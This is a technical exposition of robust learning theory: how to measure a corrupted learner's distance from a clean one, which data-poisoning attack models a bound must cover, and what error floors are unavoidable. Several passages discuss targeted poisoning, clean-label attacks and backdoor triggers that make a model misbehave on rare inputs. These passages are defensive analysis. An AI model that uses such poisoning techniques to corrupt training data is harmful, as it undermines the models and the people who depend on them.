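For Gaussians with the same mean and different covariances, Devroye and colleagues prove that the total variation is between $1/100$ and $3/2$ times the smaller of 1 and the relative Frobenius error. These bounds are loose, but they show that the relative Frobenius norm is the one to use. A variance that is 1% too large in one direction gives a total variation of about 0.002, and the same excess in all 100 directions gives about 0.03, although the spectral error is the same in both cases. The thermometer estimate has a total variation of about 0.8 from the truth. If it had set the variance of the difference to zero, the ordinary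 Frobenius error would have been only 0.0001, but the total variation would have been 1, because all the points of the fitted distribution would lie on a line that genuine points almost never hit.

Total variation doesn't measure how far probability moves. Moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 1,000,000 gives a distribution at total variation 0.01 from the original, but changes the mean by 10,000. Bounding the difference in means therefore also requires a limit on the spread. Hopkins and colleagues show that if two distributions have variance at most $\sigma^2$ and are at total variation $\varepsilon$, their means differ by at most on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Draws from the two distributions can be paired so that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs differ. Only those pairs contribute to the difference in means, and the variance limit keeps their contribution small.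 With the constant included, the bound is $2\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, or about $0.2\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

### Expected loss

When the output will be used for prediction, the natural distance is the difference in expected loss, $F(u)-F(v)$, where $F$ is the average loss on new data from the clean source. (It can be negative, if the robust output happens to predict better.) Parameter bounds convert into loss bounds if $F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. At the minimum $\theta^*$ the gradient is zero, so moving away by $r$ costs little at first:

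$$F(u) - F(\theta^*) \ \le\ \frac{L}{2}\,r^2 \qquad \text{when } \|u-\theta^*\| \le r.$$

If the loss in the running example is the squared distance from the estimate to a new point, then $L = 2$, and an estimate 0.1 away from $\mu$ adds 0.01 to an unavoidable expected loss of 100.

It is easy to misapply this bound. The clean estimate minimizes the loss on the clean training set, and that is usually not the minimum of $F$. At $v$ the gradient of $F$ is small but not zero, so the bound needs another term:

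$$F(u)-F(v) \ \le\ \|\nabla F(v)\|\,r + \frac{L}{2}\,r^2.$$

At the plain average, which is about 0.1 from $\mu$, the gradient has length 0.2. An attack that pushes the estimate another 0.1 in the same direction therefore raises the loss by $0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03$, three times the maximum of 0.01 given by the formula for the minimum.

A small difference in loss implies that the parameters are close only if the curvature of $F$ is at least some $m > 0$ in every direction, in which case $\|u-\theta^*\| \le \sqrt{2\,(F(u)-F(\theta^*))/m}$. Neural networks typically have directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so their parameters can be far apart even when the difference in loss is small.

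### The share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree

The distance between classifiers $f$ and $g$ can be measured as the probability that they disagree, $\Pr_x[f(x)\ne g(x)]$, with $x$ drawn from the clean source. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, their error rates differ by at most one percentage point. The converse is false, since two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of inputs may disagree on 2%. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), an adversary replaces a share $\eta$ of the training examples, and the goal is a classifier that disagrees with the true labels on a share of inputs barely above $\eta$.

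A linear classifier puts a flat boundary through the data and labels the two sides differently. If two boundaries pass through the centre of a Gaussian cloud of inputs at an angle $\theta$, the classifiers disagree on exactly a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the inputs, those between the boundaries. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that moving one boundary off the centre can only increase this fraction. An angle of 1.8 degrees therefore means a disagreement of at least 1%.

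For other data, the angle alone doesn't determine how often the classifiers disagree. They disagree on most inputs if most inputs lie in the narrow wedge between the boundaries, and on none if the wedge is empty. Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, call getting from angle to disagreement a hurdle that people often take for granted. They test the shape of the data on the training set instead of assuming it. When the data pass the test for a Gaussian shape, the disagreement is at most a constant times $\theta$. For strongly log-concave distributions, a broader class of bell-like shapes, their tests guarantee only a bound of a constant times $\sqrt{k}\,\theta^{1-1/k}$, and take time that grows roughly like $d^{\,k}$. With $k=2$, an angle of 0.01 could mean a disagreement of order 0.1.

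### One input that the attacker chooses

Consider a mail filter that agrees with the clean filter on 99.9% of messages, where the remaining 0.1% are the attacker's own. The clean filter blocks all of those and the corrupted one lets them all through. The disagreement share is 0.001, which many proofs would count as a success, and the attacker has everything they wanted. In general, if a set $S$ of inputs has probability $P(S)$ under the clean source, a disagreement bound $r$ gives

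$$\Pr[\,f(x)\ne g(x) \mid x \in S\,] \ \le\ \frac{r}{P(S)}.$$

For the mail filter this is $0.001/0.001 = 1$, so the bound allows the filter to fail on all of these messages. For the bound to keep the failure rate on them below 1%, $r$ would have to be 0.00001. A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only on inputs containing a rare trigger, so its disagreement share can be practically zero.

The attacker may also pick the target first and then design the corruption around it. Write $f_Y$ for the classifier learned from $Y$ and $f_X$ for the clean one. The distance then depends on whether a single attack has to serve for all inputs:

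$$\underbrace{\sup_{Y}\ \Pr_x\big[f_Y(x)\ne f_X(x)\big]}_{\text{one attack for all inputs}} \ \le\ \underbrace{\Pr_x\big[\text{some } Y \text{ gives } f_Y(x)\ne f_X(x)\big]}_{\text{a new attack for each input}}.$$

The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, and an attack can shift its weight vector, which has length 1, by 0.01 in any direction. Each shift turns the boundary by at most about 0.01 radians, so it changes the label of at most 0.3% of inputs. But an attacker who targets a particular input can shift the weight vector parallel to it. The input has length about 10, so its score changes by about 0.1. About 8% of inputs have scores within 0.1 of zero, so an attacker could change the label of any one of them, even though no single shift changes more than 0.3% of labels. The ratio of these two percentages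 grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, define the attackable rate as the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, and they give a worst-case example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label is always "negative", and the learner labels as positive the longest interval that contains no training point. With 10,000 evenly scattered training points, that interval is about 0.001 wide, so the learner is right on 99.9% of inputs. To get a particular number labelled positive, an attacker adds correctly labelled points to all the other gaps until the gap around the target is the longest. The learner is still right on at least 99.9% of inputs, but it is now wrong on the target. This works for any number that isn't itself a training point, so the attackable rate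 is 1. The attacker may need to add thousands of points, and Blum and colleagues set no limit on the number. The attack has no effect on a learner that returns the shortest interval consistent with the data, because that learner answers "negative" everywhere.

Even the best learner can protect a chosen input only partly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees the test example before changing a share $\eta$ of the training set. The lowest achievable error depends on the VC dimension $k$, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. When one of those classifiers is always right, this error is of order $k\eta$, a result the paper credits to earlier work. For example, the inputs might fall into $k$ equally common groups, each with its own unknown label. In a training set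 of $n$ examples, each group then has about $n/k$. The adversary can make all $\eta n$ changes in the group that contains the target, which corrupts a share of about $k\eta$ of that group. With $\eta = 1\%$ and $k = 10$, that is about 10% of the group.

In real models, some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to get each of 100 photographs of aeroplanes misclassified into each of nine wrong classes by poisoning 1% of the training images. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but they succeeded in all eight training runs for 59% of the photograph-and-class pairs and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17% of them. To predict which inputs are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues compute a "poisoning distance", the shortest step from the clean parameters, along the gradient for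 the wrong label, that changes the prediction for that input. Because the distance is measured in only one direction, a large value is evidence, but not proof, that an input is hard to attack.

### Randomized learners and Hampel's definition

Chornomaz and colleagues also treat the case where no available classifier is always right. In that case, a learner that makes no random choices can fail almost completely. Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the learner has to predict one more toss, and the adversary knows how that toss came out. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so if the learner predicts the majority side, an adversary who may change 100 tosses can nearly always reverse the majority, and the prediction is wrong about 98% of the time. If the learner instead predicts heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads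 to 1 when 60% are, changing 1% of the tosses moves this probability by only 0.05. The learner is then wrong 55% of the time, compared with an unavoidable 50%.

For such a learner, one compares the distributions of its output on $X$ and on $Y$. Total variation works well for yes-or-no predictions, and here it is the 0.05. (Differential privacy uses a stricter comparison, based on ratios of probabilities.) For numerical outputs it is often too harsh. A learner that always returns 0 and one that always returns 0.001 are at total variation 1. The Prohorov distance forgives near misses:

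$$d(P,Q) = \inf\{\varepsilon > 0:\ P(A) \le Q(A^\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every event } A\},$$

where $A^\varepsilon$ contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. A value of 0.001 means, in effect, that one can pair up draws from the two distributions so that they lie within 0.001 of each other except with probability 0.001. The same number serves as a length and as a probability, so the Prohorov distance depends on the units.

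Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, built the first general definition of robustness on this distance. In the notation of Zähle (2012), in *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing*, an estimator $T_n$ is robust at a distribution $P$ if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that

$$d(P,Q)\le\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\big(\text{law of } T_n \text{ under } P,\ \text{law of } T_n \text{ under } Q\big)\le\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n.$$

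For an estimator to be robust, a small change in the source of the data must change the distribution of the estimate only slightly. Huber's later version requires this only for large $n$. The condition covers both rounding and gross errors, because $d(P,Q)\le\delta$ allows a slight shift of every point and an arbitrary change to a share $\delta$ of them. Hampel proved that an estimator is robust if it computes a function of the data's distribution that is continuous in the Prohorov distance. The average isn't continuous, since moving even a tiny share of the probability far enough can shift it by any amount. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) lists the median and trimmed means as continuous. For the median, Zähle adds a condition that excludes sources with a gap exactly in the middle, such as one where half the values are 0 and half are 1,000.

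Hampel's definition differs from the guarantee in three ways. An estimator either satisfies it or does not, with no value of $r$. The source changes before the data are drawn, so no adversary sees $X$. The definition also compares the distributions of outputs rather than the outputs on a clean dataset and its corrupted version. Suppose that the clean estimate is $\mu + e$, with $e$ equally likely to point either way, and that an attack always turned it into $\mu - e$. The distribution of the estimate would stay the same, but the estimate would move by $2\|e\|$, or about 0.2 in the running example.

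*A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) extends the earlier definition to other kinds of statistical model. Zähle objects to the sharp line between robust and non-robust estimators and grades them by replacing $d(P,Q)$ with stricter distances that give more weight to the tails. The average is also continuous under a suitable weighting, but the variance is continuous only under a heavier one.

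### How bad is the failure?

None of these distances separates a harmless error from a disastrous one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes this problem in its research agenda. In *Learning Theory*, AISI asks whether one can derive bounds that connect an adversary's influence to the severity of the resulting failure, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of 100 times the correct dose. AISI says it knows of no prior work on this question.

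A suitable distance would have to start from a scale of how harmful it is, in context, to replace one output with another. The form of the output is a poor guide to harm, since changing "5 mg" to "500 mg" adds only two characters and a harmless misspelling can alter more. The distance would also have to be measured on the worst input, or on those an attacker can bring about, because an average over ordinary inputs hides rare disasters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for computing certificates, uses a crude version of such a scale. The user specifies a safe set of outputs, and the certificate limits the fraction of data points whose output an attack can push outside it. This scale only separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, so a slight overdose and a fatal one count the same.

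If outputs are random, the harm must also have an upper limit $H$. The expected harm on a given input can then rise by at most $H$ times the total variation between the clean and corrupted output distributions. Suppose a typo counts as 1 unit of harm and a fatal overdose as $H = 1{,}000{,}000$. A total variation of 0.001 then allows an increase of up to 1,000 units, so the bound is not very useful unless something outside the learner, such as a hard cap on the dose, lowers $H$.

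For a simple enough model, we can calculate how close the weights must be to their clean-data values to rule out an error of a given size. Suppose a linear model predicts the logarithm of the dose from a vector of patient data with length at most 13, and a proof guarantees that its weights are within 0.1 of the clean-data weights in Euclidean distance. The predicted logarithm then changes by at most 1.3 for every such patient, so the dose changes by a factor of at most $e^{1.3}$, about 3.7. Changing the dose by a factor of 100 would require the weights to shift by at least 0.35. This argument works because we know how the output depends on the parameters and how harm depends on the output. Nobody has established either relationship for a language model that writes discharge notes.

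| Purpose | Distance |
|---|---|
| Use the estimates, or sums of them, in fixed units | Euclidean |
| Judge shifts against the natural spread of the data | Mahalanobis; relative error for a covariance matrix |
| Work out probabilities from a fitted distribution | Total variation |
| Predict well on average | Difference in expected loss |
| Keep labels the same on ordinary inputs | Share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree |
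| Protect inputs that an attacker can choose | Disagreement on the chosen input; attackable rate |
| Control a learner that makes random choices | Total variation or Prohorov distance between output distributions |
| Limit the worst harm | Harm on the worst input, where a model allows one to bound it |

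## Which attacks the bound must cover

The guarantee covers every dataset in the attack family $\mathcal{A}(X)$ and no others. Two proofs with the same distance and the same $r$ can therefore give very different protection if one covers only random corruption and the other covers an adversary who reads all the data before corrupting it.

### From random damage to strong contamination

This table lists the main attack models, roughly from weakest to strongest.

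| Model | Points that change | What replaces them | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | $\eta n$ random points | New draws from the clean source | Nothing |
| Huber's mixture | Each point with probability $\eta$, independently | Independent draws from one distribution $Q$ | The clean source and the learner |
| Oblivious | $\eta n$ points fixed in advance | Any values fixed in advance | The clean source and the learner |
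| Malicious noise | Each point with probability $\eta$, independently | Anything | Also the points that came earlier |
| Strong contamination | Any $\eta n$ points | Anything | Also the whole clean dataset |

Iverson and colleagues include resampling as the weakest case. It involves no attacker, but the plain average in the running example still moves by about $\sqrt{2\eta d/n} = 0.014$ because 100 of the 10,000 points are new.

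Huber's 1964 mixture produces the corrupted data directly, so comparing the output with a clean estimate requires imagining a full clean dataset, some of whose points the adversary then overwrites. The number of bad points is random, usually between 80 and 120 in the running example. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines an oblivious adversary, which can also coordinate the bad points with one another but must still choose them before the clean data are drawn. The attack with 100 copies of $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ doesn't depend on seeing the data, so an oblivious adversary can use it to shift the length-checked average by 0.1.

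Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, points arrive one at a time, so the adversary sees only part of the data when it acts, and it controls a random subset of the points. Under strong contamination, which learning theorists call nasty noise, the adversary also chooses which points to corrupt. In the running example, this choice raised the shift from 0.1 to about 0.13.

### Additions, deletions and labels

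Many real adversaries can make only certain kinds of change. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, model such limits with a cost function $\rho(x,y)$ for changing a point $x$ into $y$. The average cost over the $n$ points in the dataset may not exceed 1. If $\rho = 1/\eta$ for every change, the adversary can change up to $\eta n$ points, which is strong contamination. Setting $\rho(x,y) = \infty$ forbids changing $x$ into $y$. For an adversary who can only relabel examples, $\rho$ is $1/\eta$ when only the label changes and infinite when the input changes.

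If an attacker can only delete points, the plain average of Gaussian data is already robust, because the average of the 9,900 remaining points differs from the clean average by at most the 0.04 found earlier. A single distant point can move the average anywhere if the attacker can only add points. For other tasks, deletions do more harm than additions. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) cite a 2023 result on learning an unknown distribution from a known class, which shows that every class learnable from clean data remains learnable under oblivious additions, but some classes stop being learnable under oblivious deletions.

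The narrowest family of attacks in common use allows only additions with correct labels, as in the interval example of Blum and colleagues. They show that if the attacker can add any number of examples, no number of clean examples guarantees a small attackable rate for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, unless a gap separates the two classes. Even with a gap, the number of clean examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. If the attacker can add at most $t$ examples, about $kt/\epsilon$ clean examples keep the attackable rate below $\epsilon$ for classifiers of VC dimension $k$, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. With $k = 10$, $t = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, that is about 100,000 examples.

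### One attack at a time, or all at once

Suppose the data are three fair coin tosses, the learner reports the majority side, and the adversary may overwrite one toss. A plan made in advance, such as "set the first toss to heads", changes the answer only if the first toss was tails and the other two differ, which has probability 1/4. The same is true of the other five plans, so each plan leaves the answer unchanged with probability 3/4. But an adversary who sees the tosses first can change the answer whenever they are not all alike, so the probability that no attack can change it is only 1/4.

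In general,

$$\max_{\text{plans}}\ \Pr_X[\text{the plan breaks the bound}] \ \le\ \Pr_X[\text{some plan breaks the bound}].$$

The left side is the failure rate against an oblivious adversary, and the right side is the rate against one who has seen the data. In the earlier example with 10,000 tosses and 100 changes, an oblivious adversary who overwrites 100 tosses with heads reverses the majority about 34% of the time, while an adversary who sees the tosses can reverse it about 95% of the time.

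If an attack is a plan fixed in advance, a bound that holds "for each attack, with high probability" is weaker than one that holds "with high probability, for all attacks at once". Some theorems instead define an attack as a rule that takes in $X$ and returns $Y$. The two statements are then equally strong, because one such rule returns the worst $Y$ for every $X$.

A proof can sometimes derive the stronger statement from the weaker one by adding up the failure probabilities of all the plans. In the running example, there are about $10^{242}$ ways to choose which 100 of the 10,000 points to delete. The average of any one group picked in advance lies about 1 from $\mu$, and it lies more than 3.9 from $\mu$ with probability below $10^{-249}$. The probability that at least one group's average lies that far out is therefore below $10^{-7}$. This gives the limit of 0.04 on the damage from deletions.

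### How much it helps to see the data

For estimating a Gaussian mean, seeing the data hardly helps the adversary. Canonne and colleagues note that reaching error $a$ takes on the order of $d/a^2$ points whether the adversary is oblivious or sees all the data. Seeing the data does help when the task is only to test whether the mean is zero or at least $\alpha$ away from it. In very high dimensions, the test needs about $d\eta^3/\alpha^4$ points against an oblivious adversary and $d\eta^2/\alpha^4$ against one who sees the data, up to logarithmic factors. These differ by a factor of a hundred at $\eta = 1\%$. Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that the difference disappears for polynomial-time algorithms, which seem to need the larger number in both cases.

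Blanc and Valiant prove a general equivalence for every family that a price list can describe. Take any learner that works on $n$ points against an oblivious adversary, who in their setting shifts the source of the data within the same budget. Collect a larger dataset of $m$ points, let the adversary see and corrupt it, and run the learner on $n$ points picked from it at random. The adversary doesn't know which points the learner will use, and so can't tailor the corruption to them. It is enough to have

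$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln D)^2}{\epsilon^4}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of values that a given point can take after the attack, and $\epsilon$ is the most by which the two settings may differ in the adversary's best chance of producing an output with any given property. For deletions $D$ is 2, because a point either stays or goes. For points with continuous coordinates, one first rounds them to finitely many digits.

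If the original learner is fast, the construction produces one that is also fast, but it needs a great deal of data. With $n = 10{,}000$, deletions only and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $5\times10^{19}$ points, ignoring the constant. A dataset of 10,000 points supports a subsample of about 10, even before allowing for $\epsilon$, and the average of 10 points in 100 dimensions misses $\mu$ by about 3. The theorem also applies only to properties of the output alone, such as lying within 0.2 of $\mu$, so it carries over a bound on the error but not a bound on the distance to the clean estimate, because that distance also depends on $X$.

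Some extra data is unavoidable when the adversary can see the sample. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating the size of a set from random draws. For a set of a million items, about a thousand draws produce a few repeats, and the size can be estimated from the number of repeats. This method still works if the deletions are oblivious, meaning the adversary chooses them without seeing the draws, but an adversary who sees the draws can delete the few repeats, and the task then takes roughly a million draws (both numbers leave out logarithmic factors).

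With infinitely many possible values, the equivalence can fail altogether. Lechner and colleagues construct a class of distributions that is learnable under oblivious additions but not under additions by an adversary who sees the data, however many points the learner gets. Most draws from such a distribution equal one uninformative value. A small share come from a finite set of numbers, and a still smaller share are tags, any one of which identifies the set. An adversary who can delete points removes all the tags. If the set is huge, the remaining numbers never repeat, and they look the same whether they come from the whole set or from a random part of it. An adversary who can only add points achieves the same result by adding the points that another source would have produced, including its tags, so that the data fit both sources equally well. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat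 contrived. Their result doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, whose formula has no finite value here because $D$ is infinite.

Under nasty noise, unlike malicious noise, the adversary can also choose which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for classifiers that a fast algorithm has to learn. If the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, the choice helps the adversary little. A class that is learnable to error $e$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$ is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, to error $1.01\,(e(1-\eta)+\eta)$. If the inputs have one fixed distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any constant $c$, however large, there are problems that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, while no fast algorithm does even slightly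 better than guessing under nasty noise at rate $\eta/c$. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels does not change their output. Adding a copy of a genuine example with the wrong label therefore has the same effect as deleting that example. One replacement by a nasty adversary thus amounts to two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to add the new one. Blanc and colleagues show that the factor of two is necessary under the same assumption.

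### Narrower families in which the error goes to zero

Under Huber's mixture, and therefore also under strong contamination, the error in estimating a Gaussian mean is at least of order $\eta$, no matter how many points there are. Several results from 2026 concern narrower families of attacks for which this lower bound does not hold.

In the first family, points go missing. For each possible value, the adversary picks a probability between 0 and $\eta$ that a point with that value disappears, and the learner sees how many are gone. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, cite the number of points needed for error $a$, which is, up to constant factors,

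$$n \approx \frac{d}{a^2(1-\eta)} + e^{\,C(L/a)^2}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{1-\eta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For large $n$ the error therefore falls like $L/\sqrt{\ln n}$. It reaches zero in the limit even if more than half the points may go missing.

This works because the adversary can thin out the points at any value by at most a factor of $1-\eta$. Two bell curves with centres $a$ apart differ by more than this factor beyond about $L/a$ standard deviations from the middle, so the adversary can't disguise one as the other there. But few points lie so far out. With $\eta = 50\%$, telling apart centres that differ by 0.2 requires points beyond about 3.5 standard deviations, where roughly one in 4,000 lies. A difference of 0.1 requires points beyond 6.9 standard deviations, where only about two in a trillion lie. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that, in high dimensions,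 fast algorithms need far more data than the formula gives, roughly $d^{(L/a)^2}$ points.

The second family concerns regression, where the task is to learn how a response depends on $p$ inputs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, assume clean Gaussian inputs and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response turns bad with probability $\eta$, and the adversary chooses its value in the light of the inputs. Up to constants, the best possible errors in the coefficients are

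$$\underbrace{\sigma\Big(\sqrt{p/n} + \eta\Big)}_{\text{inputs and responses corrupted}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sigma\Big(\sqrt{p/n} + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\ln(n\eta^2/p + e)}}\Big)}_{\text{only responses corrupted}}.$$

The estimator achieves this improvement by relying on points with large inputs. If bad responses shift the typical response at an input $x$ by $\sigma\eta$, the estimated slope is off by only $\sigma\eta/|x|$, which shrinks as $|x|$ grows. With one input variable, $\eta = 10\%$ and a million points, the second term falls from $0.1\sigma$ to about $0.03\sigma$. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve this improvement.

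The error can go to zero only if chance decides which responses are corrupted. An adversary who chooses them can corrupt only responses at large inputs, and the error then has a floor of order $\sigma\eta$. If the corrupted noise is independent of the inputs, the error is $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}/(1-\eta)$, which goes to zero with $p/n$ even when most responses are corrupted.

In the third family, the adversary acts before the noise is added. Each point is a centre plus random noise of a known shape, and the adversary may move the centres of a fraction $\eta$ of the points but can't change the noise. Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, call this a noise-oblivious adversary. The attack with 100 copies of $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ is outside this family because identical copies lack the random noise. With noise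 added, those points would have length about 14, and the length check would remove most of them.

The shape of the noise determines how fast the error can fall. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, show that these numbers of points are enough for error $a$, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\text{Gaussian noise: } d\,e^{O((\eta/a)^2)}, \qquad \text{Laplace noise: } \frac{d\,\eta^2}{a^4}.$$

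A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. In one dimension with $\eta = 1\%$, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about $10^8$ points with Laplace noise, ignoring constants. With Gaussian noise, the number of points is exponential in 100, and a matching lower bound shows that exponential growth is unavoidable.

The method averages the wave $e^{i\omega x}$ over the data at various frequencies $\omega$. This average is the product of two factors, one depending only on the noise and the other only on the centres. Since the shape of the noise is known, we can divide out its factor. The result is within $2\eta$ of the pure wave $e^{i\omega\mu}$, which we can use to find $\mu$. Two candidates for $\mu$ at distance $a$ give clearly different waves only at frequencies of order $\eta/a$ or more. At high frequencies the factor for Gaussian noise is tiny, so dividing by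 it greatly magnifies the sampling error, while the factor for Laplace noise shrinks slowly. For some unusual kinds of noise, the factor is exactly zero beyond a certain frequency, so the error can't go to zero.

Fast algorithms exist in this case. Kalavasis and colleagues give one for Laplace noise that needs a number of points polynomial in $d/a$. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, they cite *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) for an algorithm that needs about $d/a^2 + 2^{O(1/a^2)}$ points.

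### Choosing a family

Deciding which attacks the bound must cover starts with listing who can change the data and when. A typist's slips don't depend on the other records, so Huber's mixture describes them well. Someone who fills in a survey form before the other answers arrive is an oblivious attacker, who can only add records and can't base them on the others. A contractor who labels photographs can change only the labels, but sees all the photographs and can choose which labels to falsify. Strong contamination covers anyone who can edit the finished dataset.

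Keeping the data secret is a weak reason to choose a narrower family of attacks, even though it would seem to make the last kind of adversary oblivious. Canonne and colleagues mention secrecy as a possible partial defence, but Blanc and Valiant conclude from their equivalence that it adds little robustness. Secrecy can also fail without anyone noticing.

The next step is to turn the list into a number. If three hostile contributors can each submit 50 records, 150 of 10,000 records may be bad, and $\eta$ is 1.5%. What counts is the share that reaches the learner. If a cleaning step then discards 2,000 genuine records and none of the bad ones, $\eta$ rises to 1.9%. A random number of errors needs some allowance on top. With an error rate of 1%, the number of bad points among 10,000 exceeds 135 with probability below one in a thousand, so a proof for strong contamination at $\eta = 1.35\%$ covers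 nearly every case. (For web text, a fixed count of bad documents may describe the threat better than a share.)

When in doubt, it is safer to assume the wider family of attacks and the larger share of corrupted data, because a bound for a wide family also holds for every family inside it. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, work out how this affects the amount of data needed to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to a constant factor, withstanding arbitrary changes at a share $\eta$ takes no more data than withstanding additions at $2\eta$. Allowing for an adversary who sees the data increases the amount needed by no more than raising the share by 1% would, from $\eta$ to $1.01\eta$.

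For some pairs of distributions, slightly overestimating the share $\eta$ means collecting far more data than necessary. Slightly underestimating it can be worse, because the standard robust test, set for the smaller share, then does no better than guessing, however much data it gets.

For the 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, covering the wider family of attacks adds little error. Under strong contamination the error cannot go to zero, but at $\eta = 1\%$ the floor is of order 0.01, well below the sampling error of 0.1.

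## Whether any learner can meet the bound

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner can fail to meet a closeness bound, because the corrupted data may fit two different clean sources equally well. The greatest possible distance between two such sources determines a lower bound on $r$.

### Two sources that look alike

If one coordinate of the running example has a mean of either 0 or 0.025, the two possible bell curves are about 0.01 apart in total variation distance. An adversary who may add points until they make up 1% of the data can make the two cases indistinguishable. Whichever mean is true, the adversary adds points where the other curve is higher, in proportion to the gap. In both cases, the data then follow the higher of the two curves at each point, $\max(p_1, p_2)$, rescaled to have area 1. No learner can tell which mean is true, however many points it sees, and any estimate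 is at least 0.0125 away from one of them.

The area under the upper outline is $1+\mathrm{TV}$, and the added part is $\mathrm{TV}$, so the disguise needs a bad share of $\mathrm{TV}/(1+\mathrm{TV})$. An adversary limited to $\eta$ can therefore make two sources look alike whenever

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2) \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

An adversary who replaces points can do more, by turning both sources into their halfway mixture $(p_1+p_2)/2$. This changes only half of the total variation distance on each side, so the limit rises to $2\eta$. For unit Gaussians at $\eta = 1\%$, means 0.05 apart then look alike, and the forced error is 0.025. (These figures allow the number of changed points to vary around 100. A strict limit of 100 lowers them slightly.)

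In one dimension the median meets this floor. An adversary who adds points does the most damage by putting them all on one side, which moves the median to the 50.5th percentile of the genuine points, about 0.0125 from $\mu$. An adversary who replaces points can move it by the 0.025 found earlier, which again equals the floor. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls the error that remains after subtracting ordinary sampling error the "cost of contamination", and concludes that the median completely resolves the one-dimensional Gaussian problem.

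More dimensions hardly raise the floor. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives an estimator whose error is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the floor in any dimension, when corruption only adds points and data are plentiful. The median along each direction confines $\mu$ to a slab of width 0.025. Any two points that lie in all the slabs are at most 0.025 apart, since the slab for the direction of the line joining them contains both. The points that lie in all the slabs therefore fit into a ball of radius $0.025/\sqrt2 \approx 0.018$, whatever the dimension, and the centre of that ball is the estimate.

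### The modulus of continuity

The same reasoning applies to any quantity $\theta(p)$ that one wants to know about a source $p$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the family of sources that one considers possible for the clean data. The modulus of continuity is the largest difference in $\theta$ between two members of the family within a given total variation distance:

$$\mathfrak{m}(t) = \sup\{\mathrm{dist}(\theta(p_1),\theta(p_2)) :\ p_1,p_2\in\mathcal{G},\ \mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2)\le t\}.$$

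With unlimited data and replacement of a share $\eta$, every learner has a worst-case error of at least $\mathfrak{m}(2\eta)/2$, by the halfway mixture. A simple learner has an error of at most $\mathfrak{m}(2\eta)$, so the modulus determines the smallest possible worst-case error to within a factor of two. This learner picks the member of $\mathcal{G}$ nearest to the corrupted distribution in total variation and reports its $\theta$. The true source is within $\eta$ of the corrupted distribution, so the nearest member is too, and the source and that member are at most $2\eta$ apart. Both belong to $\mathcal{G}$, so their values of $\theta$ differ by at most $\mathfrak{m}(2\eta)$. Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, showed that such an estimator is at most twice as sensitive to corruption as the best estimator that is correct on clean sources.

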